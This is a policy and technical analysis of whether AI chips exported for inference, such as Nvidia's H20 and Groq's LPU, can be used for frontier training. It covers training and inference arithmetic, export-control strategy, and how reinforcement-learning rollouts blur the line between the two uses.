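# Whether AI Data Centers Exported for Inference Can Be Used for Training

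## Training, inference and the case for exporting one without the other

An artificial intelligence data center is a building full of specialized chips that can do both training and inference. *Training* changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. *Inference* runs a model with its weights fixed, to serve users or to generate text for any other purpose. The United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, has restricted their sale to its adversaries since 2022. Several proposals for exports to other countries, and some for exports to China, would supply computing power for inference while keeping the lead in training in the United States. This works only if the exported chips are not then used for training.

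### One question, one model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through the model's layers, and in each layer the chip multiplies them by large grids of weights and adds up the results. The model then outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a likely one, such as "Canberra". Engineers call this process a forward pass. To continue the answer, the software appends the new token and runs another forward pass, repeating this until the answer is complete, without changing any of the weights.

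Meta's Llama 3-70B has 70.4 billion weights, or parameters, according to *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, part of an online textbook for JAX, Google's machine-learning software. In a forward pass, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. For Llama 3-70B, that is 141 billion operations per token, or about 70 trillion for a 500-token answer.

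A FLOP, the unit of computation used here, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Writers often write the total and the rate with the same letters, so JAX's *How to Scale Your Model* uses "FLOPs" for the total number of additions and multiplications in a job and "FLOPs/s" for the number a chip performs per second.

Training begins with the same forward pass, on text whose next token the software already knows. The software compares the model's scores with the token that came next and computes the error. Then, in the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to that error. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. One computes the correction for the layer's own weights, and the other computes the error to pass to the layer before it. Each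 takes 2 operations per parameter per token, which, with the 2 from the forward pass, makes 6. Finally, the software adjusts every weight slightly and moves on to more text.

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* writes the rule as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the total number of operations in a training run, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) taught the same formula in a University of Washington course in March. It leaves out some smaller terms, among them the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For running a model, replace the 6 with a 2. Training Llama 3-70B on an illustrative 10 trillion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much arithmetic as generating 30 trillion tokens of answers.

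Most of that arithmetic usually goes into *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Developers then use post-training to improve the model at particular tasks. *US AI Policy Is Stuck in Training Mode* (Omaar, 2025) describes inference as the phase in which a finished model responds to user requests. That description matches the definition based on fixed weights as long as people run models only to serve users.

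### Why the two jobs load a chip differently

Before a chip can multiply by a weight, it has to fetch the weight from memory. *Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors, and it often limits how fast the chip can generate text.

Llama 3-70B shows why. At two bytes per weight the model fills 141 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the chips read all 141 gigabytes and perform 141 billion operations, which is one operation per byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reads 3.4 terabytes a second, according to Somala, in *Ban the H20*, and Nvidia rates it at about 1,000 trillion operations a second at this precision. It could perform nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule:

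attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I.

In this formula, P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the job performs per byte. When I is 1, an H100 reaches 3.4 trillion operations a second, about a third of one percent of its peak.

When a chip reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so each weight it fetches serves hundreds or thousands of tokens. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare this phase to training, which also processes long stretches of known text at once. Generation has to go in order, because each token depends on the one before. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation when generating as when reading the prompt.

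Operators recover part of the loss by generating answers for many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. But each conversation has its own stored record of earlier tokens, which the chip must reread at each step no matter how many users it serves. Somala estimates that chips typically use about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity when generating text and 30 to 50 percent when training.

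This imbalance makes an "inference chip" possible. A designer can reduce a chip's arithmetic throughput, keep its memory bandwidth, and still have a chip that generates text well. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) states that a watt used for bandwidth produces more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic.

Pretraining also differs in how many chips have to work together. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need more than 300 years for the run of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand of them could finish in about twelve days if they worked as one machine. In the usual arrangement, each group of chips processes a different slice of the text and computes its own corrections to the weights. The groups must combine these corrections before any of them starts the next step. This exchange happens at every step and can involve as much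 data as the model itself holds, and one slow connection keeps thousands of chips waiting. Training clusters therefore have dense networks, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes these clusters as thousands of chips acting as a single system.

Inference has no such step. A large model still needs several chips, because a 141-gigabyte model does not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, but two groups of chips that serve different users do not need to exchange data. Ma and Patterson write that before large language models, inference usually ran on one chip, while training needed a supercomputer.

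Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, while Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls it far less tied to location than inference. Both are right, because a training cluster can be in any country with enough electricity, but its chips must be close together. Inference can be spread over many small sites, but it benefits from being near users because distance adds delay. A company that wants foreign customers therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to put inference capacity abroad than to train there.

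### The hedge

Policymakers disagree about what will decide international competition in AI. Some expect the country with the most capable ("frontier") models to win, because breakthroughs compound and are hard for rivals to copy. Others expect rivals to copy quickly, and the lasting advantage to go to whoever supplies the chips, cloud services and models that the rest of the world uses. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay republished by Kritik Bakış, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that every confident strategy rests on a hidden assumption about which view is right. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman advise Washington to pick the future it thinks most likely, then hedge with policies that would work in several futures and policies it can reverse.

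Exporting inference capacity while keeping training at home is one way to follow that advice. A comparison with the alternatives shows its appeal.

| Policy | If adoption decides | If frontier capability decides |
|---|---|---|
| Keep computing power at home | Rivals supply the foreign markets | The exporter keeps its lead |
| Export without limits | The exporter's technology spreads | Other countries can train rival frontier models |
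| Export inference capacity only | The exporter's technology spreads | The exporter still holds the training capacity |

The option in the bottom row seems to involve no tradeoff because its last entry assumes that capacity exported for inference will be used only for inference. If foreign sites can train frontier models, the result is the same as in the row above.

On adoption, Omaar argues that American models can compete abroad only where there is infrastructure near the users, and gives Microsoft's data center plans in Kenya as an example. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) also recommends focusing export promotion on cloud services and models. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, and 14 percent in China. It adds that an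 American-run data center in Kenya remains largely foreign-operated, and that the host does not automatically control the models on it. The host government does gain some power over the site, because it can regulate, tax and inspect it.

The hedge takes three forms, and they differ in how much control the exporter keeps after the deal.

An exporter can sell chips suited to inference. The main example is Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced arithmetic performance that the company made for the Chinese market. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, sets out the fullest argument for selling it, though he does not fully endorse that argument. It holds that the H20 is "for deployment, not development", because a country with nothing better could not build a competitive frontier model. American controls had targeted China's frontier models and left its wider economy alone. Beijing would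 take a ban on inference chips as a sign that this aim had changed, and the ban might provoke a reaction that the United States, being in the lead, has no reason to want. Leicht grants that the line between the two uses has blurred, but maintains that the strategic distinction survives. After delivery, the seller can influence the buyer only through decisions about later shipments.

The exporter can also license a foreign data center to hold more powerful chips on the understanding that it will mainly serve users. The license then limits use through terms on who operates the site, who may use it, and for what, whereas a sale relies on the chip's design. The agreements that President Trump announced in the Gulf in May 2025 could take this form, although Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted at the time that it was not publicly known what rights the US government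 would keep over the use of the chips.

The third possibility is renting, or *remote access*, in which the customer buys hours of computing over a network and never holds the hardware. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, suggests that Washington may have had strategic reasons for leaving such rentals to Chinese companies largely unregulated until then. Doing so preserved market share for American suppliers, gave the government some view of what Chinese developers were doing, and left the option of restricting rentals later. The provider can also end the service at once. Leicht likes renting as a way to ban exports of the H20 while Nvidia still earns money from the chip, but thinks it would be poor consolation for Beijing, which would not want its economy to depend on data centers abroad that others can switch off.

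### An assumption that often went unstated

Some advocates have described the hedge openly. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while providing "subfrontier" computing power to partners elsewhere. Sullivan drew the line by use rather than size in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that data centers with American chips should spread around the world, including to the Gulf, but that leading-edge training runs should not take place there.

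More often, policies assumed the distinction without anyone defending it. Somala traces US chip controls to a belief that larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, which made training hardware the thing to restrict. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also measured the frontier in training operations, and its drafters meant to keep a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind it, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales to China by calling the chip Nvidia's "fourth-best". That ranking describes the chip's overall quality but not whether it suits training or inference. Brookings addressed the question directly only in August 2026, when it began a research project on which kinds of AI work can be done in which countries, and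 under what conditions.

### What has to be true

The hedge rests on three premises.

- Inference hardware trains poorly. A country that owns only such hardware should find frontier training far slower or costlier than the exporter does. This is a question of degree, because data centers use the same families of chips for both jobs, and Ma and Patterson note that inference versions have historically been scaled-down training systems. Chip sales lean on this premise hardest, since the seller has little else to rely on after delivery.
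- Inference adds little to frontier development. Running a finished model, however often, should bring its operator not much closer to a better one. All three forms of the hedge need this. A license that forbids training would be no help if the premise failed, because the operator could keep to every term of it and still advance.
- A change of use would be slow, visible or preventable. Suppose the exported chips can train well after all. The hedge still holds if the exporter can block the switch, or can see it coming early enough to respond. A slow change that nobody notices gives no protection, and neither does a visible one if the exporter has no answer to it. Licensed data centers and rentals depend mainly on this premise, since both can involve chips that are fully capable of training.

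## What chips sold for inference can train

The debate over the hedge's first premise, that inference hardware trains poorly, has mostly been about one chip, the H20. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* reported that Nvidia designed it to fall just within the US limits on sales to China. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed, which those limits measured, and left most of its other specifications unchanged. How much the reduction hurts training depends on what each job needs.

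### What each job needs from a chip

Arithmetic speed largely sets the pace of pretraining, and memory bandwidth sets the pace of generating text. Four other properties matter as well.

Memory size is one limit on what these chips can train. To run a model, the chips hold its weights and the key-value cache, a stored record of each conversation. To train it, they hold the weights, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the optimizer states, which are running records that determine how much each weight changes at each step. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the optimizer states at several times the size of the weights when training updates the whole model. If they are four times the size of the weights, training Llama 3-70B needs about 705 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, compared with 141 gigabytes to run it.

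The links between chips matter more for training, because the chips keep exchanging results. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), which describes ByteDance's system for training large models, gives a rule for "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts:

R ≈ 1.5 × h × (link speed ÷ arithmetic speed).

R is the time the chips spend computing divided by the time they spend communicating, and h is the width of an expert's inner layer. When R is above 1, the chips can send data while they compute and lose little time. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast links has a high R, so communication slows it less than it would slow a chip with faster arithmetic.

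Number formats affect both training and inference. A chip that supports 8-bit numbers can usually process them at twice its 16-bit rate. ByteDance's engineers found that the model's error fell in the same way during training in both formats, although developers had worried that 8-bit numbers would be too imprecise.

Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed a developer gets. Nvidia's CUDA is the most mature set of tools. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a test in which AMD's MI300X, rated at 1,307 trillion operations a second, reached only about 620. It was slower in practice than an H100, which has a lower rating.

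### The H20 beside the H100

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which half of the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the useful figure is half as large. *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) gives the peak as 989.5 trillion. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists the H20 at 148 trillion.

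| Property | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 15% |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 15% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119% |
| Links to other chips in the server | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 400 W | 57% |
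| Software | CUDA | CUDA | same |

The H20 has 85 percent less computing power than the H100 but about a fifth more memory and memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis estimated that it runs language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100, which is close to the gain expected from the extra bandwidth alone.

The H20 has 20 percent more memory than the H100, but two H20s running Llama 3-70B can hold nearly three times as many conversations as two H100s. Once the model is loaded, the H100s have 19 of their 160 gigabytes left for conversations, and the H20s have 51. A 4,000-token conversation takes up about 1.3 gigabytes, so the H100s have room for 14 and the H20s for 39.

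This advantage is limited because the H20 can perform only 37 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, against nearly 300 for the H100. When a pair of H20s serves more than about 37 users at once, arithmetic starts to limit how fast they can multiply by the weights, while the H100s can still add users with little slowdown. The H20 is further behind at reading prompts. Reading a 10,000-token prompt with Llama 3-70B takes 1.4 quadrillion operations, or at least 1.4 seconds at the arithmetic speed of one H100 and 9.5 seconds at that of one H20. The H20 is therefore good for generating long answers but mediocre for reading long documents.

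### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Consider a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times the public estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Its length is

time = C ÷ (N × S × u),

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, S the rated speed of each, and u the utilization, the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve. With 100,000 H100s at 35 percent utilization, the run takes about 33 days. With 100,000 H20s it takes about 220. An owner of H20s who wanted to finish in 33 days would need about 670,000 of them. The handicap is a factor of nearly seven, in time or in number of chips.

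Thirty-five percent is a realistic figure for the H100. Nvidia's engineers report in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) that each H100 performed 368 trillion operations a second when they trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 chips. That is 37 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak, but they used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.

The evidence on the H20 is mixed. ByteDance's engineers trained the same model on 32 chips of each of several types and found that utilization fell as the chips got faster, partly because memory bandwidth had not increased as much as arithmetic speed. A slow chip with plenty of bandwidth, like the H20, should therefore have higher utilization. If the H20 reached 50 percent, the run would take 156 days.

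*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result. It compared the H20 with the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, at the update stage of reinforcement learning. By rated speed, five H20s should have matched one of the study's H800s, but its costs per token and rental prices imply that it took about nine. The researchers blame the difficulty of coordinating so many chips. Their servers exchanged data at only 5 gigabytes a second, and their models had at most 14 billion parameters, so a well-built pretraining cluster should do better. If the same penalty applied, the example run would take nearly 13 months.

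Slower chips need more hours to train a model, but each hour is cheaper. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the Ling Team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, lists hourly costs for five unnamed chips. One has the H100's arithmetic speed and memory and costs 27.5 yuan an hour. Another, whose figures match the H20's almost exactly, costs 5.64 yuan. At those prices, the example run costs about 2.2 billion yuan on the fast chips and 3.0 billion on the slow ones, a premium of 37 percent. Yan and colleagues' measurements imply a far larger premium, with each training token costing about three times as much on H20s. Electricity adds to the cost, since the H20s would use nearly four times as much if every chip drew its maximum power.

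Ant Group pretrained Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens without relying on top chips. It used all five types and estimates that lower-specification hardware cut the computing cost by about 20 percent. Moving between types caused problems because some operations were missing or behaved differently on some chips, and tiny rounding differences built up over the run until the results diverged. The run was also small by frontier standards. Only 28.8 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, so by the usual formula it took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/64 of the compute in the example.

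### Leicht and Somala on the H20

Leicht and Somala both treat the H20 as a chip for running models, and they reach opposite conclusions about selling it to China.

Leicht's case depends on the claim that a country with only H20s could not build a "competitive" frontier model, though he accepts that the chip can improve and customize a pretrained model. He also argues that Chinese companies that keep buying Nvidia's chips delay adapting their software to Chinese chips, and he thinks this delay could benefit the United States more than the inference capacity benefits China. He expects Chinese factories to meet the country's needs eventually, so the exports would matter for only a few years.

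Leicht also raises an objection he considers weighty. Every H20 that serves users in China frees a comparable Huawei chip, which China could sell abroad to compete with American suppliers. Imported H20s could also free China's better chips for training, an effect known as substitution. Some people conclude that the controls should limit China's total computing power. Leicht replies that Beijing would see such a limit, like a ban on the H20, as aimed at its wider economy.

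Somala calls the H20 a loophole. He argues that running models is now also a way to improve them, through reasoning models, agents and automated research, so controls aimed at training hardware miss a growing part of the problem. He favors acting early because chips stay useful for inference longer than for training. A chip one generation old may still deliver 60 to 70 percent of the current generation's inference performance, but it soon becomes obsolete for training. Export controls already take one or two years to have their full effect, and stockpiled H20s would lengthen that delay.

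Some of Somala's evidence weakens the case for the H20 as a superior inference chip. He describes a technique from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that shrinks the stored record of each conversation by more than 90 percent. For short and medium-length conversations, this shifts the bottleneck from memory toward arithmetic, where the H20 is weak. The H20 keeps its advantage in very long conversations, which Somala considers the most important for agents and research.

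The 10²⁶ example shows that Leicht's claim depends on how many chips China gets. The run would take six years with 10,000 H20s. But Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. With 100,000 of those, the run could finish in about 220 days, and about 670,000 could match the 100,000 H100s. However, these chips belonged to many companies and were busy serving users. It also isn't clear that anyone could keep 670,000 of them working together, since the ByteDance jobs used somewhat more than 10,000. Still, these are problems of organization and cost, and a government that cared enough could overcome much of them.

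Leicht's word "competitive" is easier to defend. In the 220 days that the H20s need for one run, the owner of the H100s could complete six and learn from each. The same number of Nvidia's newer B200s, which each perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, would need only 15 days at the same utilization, so the H20's disadvantage has already grown from a factor of seven to a factor of fifteen. The delay matters more for larger runs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s eleven months and 100,000 H20s about six years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A buyer limited to H20s could still train models, but it would finish later than its competitors, and the delay would grow with each new generation of chips that it cannot buy.

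A million H20s would be a substantial training resource even if inference added nothing to capability. Somala does not use this argument for a ban. He assumes, as Leicht does, that the H20 matters for inference, and his case depends on inference adding a good deal to capability. The chips' value for training makes unlimited sales hard to defend on Leicht's grounds, but whether to allow a small, capped quantity depends on Somala's claim about inference.

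### Chips with too little memory to train

The H20 is a general-purpose chip with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. The language processing unit, or LPU, from the American startup Groq instead has very little memory. An H100 stores a model's weights in memory chips mounted beside the processor, while an LPU stores them on the processor itself in SRAM, which is very fast but takes up so much space that only a little fits. The first LPU had 230 megabytes, so running a model with 70 billion parameters took about 576 of them.

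Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, in a deal reported at about $20 billion, and now sells a successor, the Groq 3 LPU. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes a second, about 45 times the H100's bandwidth. Nvidia sells the chips in racks of 256. Peddie's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* reports that the system generated more than 3,400 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

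Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* lists the LPU at 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, four times as many as the H20. Ranking the two chips by that number would make the LPU look better for training.

The Groq LPU's memory makes it a poor choice for training. The 705 gigabytes needed to train Llama 3-70B would fit on nine H100s or eight H20s, but they would fill the SRAM of 1,410 LPUs, or five and a half racks, and the intermediate results would need more. Each rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary memory, which could hold all of this data, but it is much slower, so the chips would wait for data and the buyer would lose the speed that justifies the design. The software is also an obstacle, because Groq's compiler fixes the timing of every operation in advance, and someone would have to write and tune a version for the backward pass.

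Some chips that rely on SRAM can train models. Cerebras, another American company, makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a separate memory system for models of up to 24 trillion parameters. The processor is built for training, but OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity for inference.

LPUs could probably generate rollouts, the attempts at tasks that a model makes during reinforcement learning, because this takes only forward passes. The operator would have to load new weights into hundreds of chips each time the learner updated the model. LPUs also work best when serving a few users very quickly, but most rollouts can run in large batches, where cost per token matters more than speed. LPUs would be most useful for long tasks in which each step must wait for the previous one. A country with only LPUs would still need other chips for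 the learner.

Whether China will get any Groq chips is disputed. In March 2026 Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for the Chinese market that would be available in May. One source said the chips were not downgraded and could be adapted to work with other systems. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false".

In August The Information reported that Nvidia planned small LPU shipments to China by the end of the year and already had several orders. The standard LPU works alongside Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which Nvidia cannot sell in China, so the company had reportedly rewritten the software to pair the LPU with processors available there. The chip was unchanged because it already met US export rules. Nvidia denied this report too, saying that it had no LPU sales in China "today" and no "China-specific" LPU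 on its roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* noted that this denial was narrower than Huang's. It would not rule out later sales of the standard chip, which both reports described. Beijing might also block LPU purchases, as it did with the H20 in 2025. It only recently agreed to some imports of the more powerful H200.

### Whether specialization is separating the two

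Chips are becoming more specialized. Google has reportedly split the eighth generation of its AI chip, the TPU, into one version for training and another for inference. Qualcomm's AI200, an inference-only card, has 768 gigabytes of cheap, slow memory, almost the reverse of the LPU's design. If specialized inference chips came to dominate the market, an exporter could sell hardware that was hard to train on, and the first premise would be more likely to hold.

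General-purpose graphics chips, which can be used for both training and inference, still bring in about 80 percent of the revenue from AI accelerators, and Amazon sells its latest Trainium chips for both jobs. Developers can also train a model on a mix of chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which models how a developer might evade limits on computing power, cites experiments that mixed several types of hardware in one training run without harming the model. It finds that the best choice for such a developer is often the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed.

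Some new hardware also specializes in one part of inference. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* describes two such Nvidia products, the Rubin CPX for reading prompts and the Groq racks for generating answers. Reading prompts takes a lot of arithmetic, as training does, so hardware that is good at it will tend to have the speed that the H20 lost. The Groq racks run each layer of a model jointly with Vera Rubin chips, which Nvidia describes as the general-purpose part of the system. A foreign data center that bought the full system for inference would therefore also get some of the best training chips on the market. An exporter could send the Groq racks alone, but the buyer would then have to supply the other processors, as in the arrangement that The Information described for China.

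## How reinforcement learning turns inference into training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and only adjusting the weights is training. This weakens the hedge's second premise, that inference adds little to frontier development, because a data center that only generates text can do much of the work of producing a better model.

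### One step of the loop

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a repeating cycle of generation, evaluation and updating. To improve a model at mathematics, for example, the software first draws a batch of problems whose answers it already has. The chips running the model then generate a group of rollouts for each problem. The rollouts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports using 512 problems per step with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 8,192 rollouts.

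Next, a grader scores every rollout. In mathematics it can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming it can run tests on the code. For tasks such as writing, which have no single right answer, another language model can judge the rollout against a rubric. The software then compares each rollout with the others in its group:

A = (r − μ) ÷ (σ + ε).

Here r is the rollout's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A is the rollout's "advantage". If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6.

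The learner runs a forward and a backward pass over the rollouts. It changes the weights so that the tokens in correct rollouts become more probable and those in wrong ones less probable. Then it sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next step begins. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, even though generating it took as much computation as any other.

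This formula comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025). An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second model to predict how well a rollout will score. *HetRL* (2025) divides PPO into six computing tasks. Four only run a model forward, and two change weights.

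Training repeats the loop many times. *History Rhymes* (He, Li et al., 2025) reports that a full run typically goes through its set of problems 50 to 100 times. In one of the paper's runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps because the model learned to reason at greater length, so the need for inference grew during the run.

The chips that generate rollouts run the same software that companies use to serve customers, but the software must also record the probability the model assigned to each token, which the learner needs. The operator of a foreign site licensed only for inference could generate rollouts continuously and send them to a learner elsewhere.

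### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In the synchronous version of the loop, the learner waits until the chips have finished every rollout in the batch. All the rollouts then come from the current weights, which keeps training stable, but rollouts vary so much in length that many chips finish early and sit idle. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that three-quarters of responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. In a run that He and colleagues monitored, the chip that finished first was idle for about 76 percent of the rollout phase.

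Developers can run the rollouts and the learner in turn on the same chips, or run them on separate sets of chips. Separate sets let each job use the hardware that suits it, but in a synchronous system the learner's chips sit idle while the others generate rollouts. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RolloutPipe* with a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that the learner was idle 47 to 52 percent of the time. In one test, the first group of rollouts was ready after 200 seconds, but the learner didn't start until the last group was ready at 400 seconds. Letting the learner start on each group as soon as it was ready cut the time per step by 31 to 42 percent.

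The asynchronous version removes more of the waiting. The rollout chips keep generating while the learner works, so some rollouts come from weights that are one or more updates old. If the weights are too old, the learner corrects mistakes that the model no longer makes, so developers limit their age. Li and colleagues found that, with a limit of one update, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model rose in almost the same way under synchronous and asynchronous training. But they followed the model for only 30 updates, and *RollPacker* says that many developers still avoid asynchronous training because it can make the model less accurate.

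A loop that tolerates old rollouts also tolerates delay, so the chips that generate rollouts can be in a different building from the learner, or in a different country if the connection can deliver new weights in time.

### How much of the time goes to rollouts

Several research groups have timed the synchronous loop. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) covers the widest range of conditions, with three types of chips and average response lengths from 70 to more than 9,000 tokens.

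| Measurement | Model and task | Longest response allowed | Chips | Time spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, mathematics | 16,000 tokens | Production cluster | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion, code | 16,000 | Production cluster | 84% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion | 32,000 or more | Production cluster | over 95% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 billion, mathematics | 16,000 | 32 H800s | 72% |
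| Gao and colleagues | 14 billion, code | 16,000 | 32 H800s | 66% |
| Yang and colleagues | 14 billion, mathematics | 16,000 | 4 H100s | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 billion, mathematics | 16,000 | 4 A800s | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 billion, short programs | 8,000 | 4 RTX 4090s | 32% |

Most of the remaining time goes to the learner. In the *RollPacker* measurements, the learner took 21 to 23 percent of the time and grading took 5 to 13 percent.

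The length of the generated text explains much of the spread. The short programs averaged 70 tokens, and generating them took less time than learning from them. But the limit on length doesn't reliably predict the share of time spent on rollouts. The two 14-billion-parameter mathematics runs had the same limit and used chips with the same arithmetic speed, yet rollouts took 72 percent of the time in one and 55 percent in the other. In the run with the higher share, most responses were short and a few were very long, so most chips sat idle until the long responses finished, and the learner had little text to process. In the other run, the median response was about 7,500 tokens, so the learner had far more text to process.

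The highest figures may not be typical. Most of these researchers were presenting a faster way to generate rollouts, so they had reason to study jobs with slow rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues, whose paper is a survey, measured 49 percent with ordinary production prompts and 58 percent with a version that required longer reasoning.

### Why the share of time differs from the share of arithmetic

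Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes 6. If the learner uses every token once, generation accounts for 25 percent of the operations.

It takes much more than 25 percent of the time because memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. On H100s, Yang and colleagues found that the arithmetic units were active 10 percent of the time during rollouts and 56 percent of the time in the learner. With these rates as a rough measure of utilization, the share of chip time is

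share = (2k ÷ a) ÷ (2k ÷ a + 6 ÷ b),

where k is the number of tokens generated for each token the learner uses, a is the activity rate during rollouts, and b is the rate in the learner. When k is 1, the two terms are 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 and 6 ÷ 0.56 = 10.7, so rollouts take about 65 percent of the time.

Many developers generate more rollouts than they use, because they discard groups in which every rollout scored the same. If they discard half of the rollouts, k is 2, and generation accounts for 40 percent of the arithmetic and 79 percent of the time. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a step needed up to 5.7 times the planned number of rollouts to get enough useful groups. At 5.7 times, the formula puts generation at 91 percent of the step's time.

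The estimate of 65 percent is somewhat higher than the 52 to 59 percent that Yang and colleagues measured on H100s. Most of the difference arises because their learner also ran a frozen copy of the original model over each rollout, a common way to keep the new model from drifting too far. This added 2 operations per parameter, and with 8 operations in the learner instead of 6, the formula gives 58 percent. The formula leaves out grading and the time chips spend waiting for stragglers.

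The result also depends on the chip. An H20 generates text about as fast as an H100 but has 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. If both jobs ran on H20s with the learner at the same utilization, the learner's term would rise from 10.7 to about 71, and rollouts would take only 22 percent of the time. An operator with only H20s would therefore have most of them running the learner, which they do slowly.

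### Rollouts on cheaper and mixed chips

Generating rollouts and learning from them need different things from a chip, so a developer can save money by buying different chips for each. Yan and colleagues, who found that the H20 performs poorly at learning compared with the H800, also measured rollouts. Each generated token cost 2.72 times as much on the H800, because the H800 rented for $5.28 an hour and the H20 for $1.85, while the study's figures imply that the H20 generated about 95 percent as many tokens per hour.

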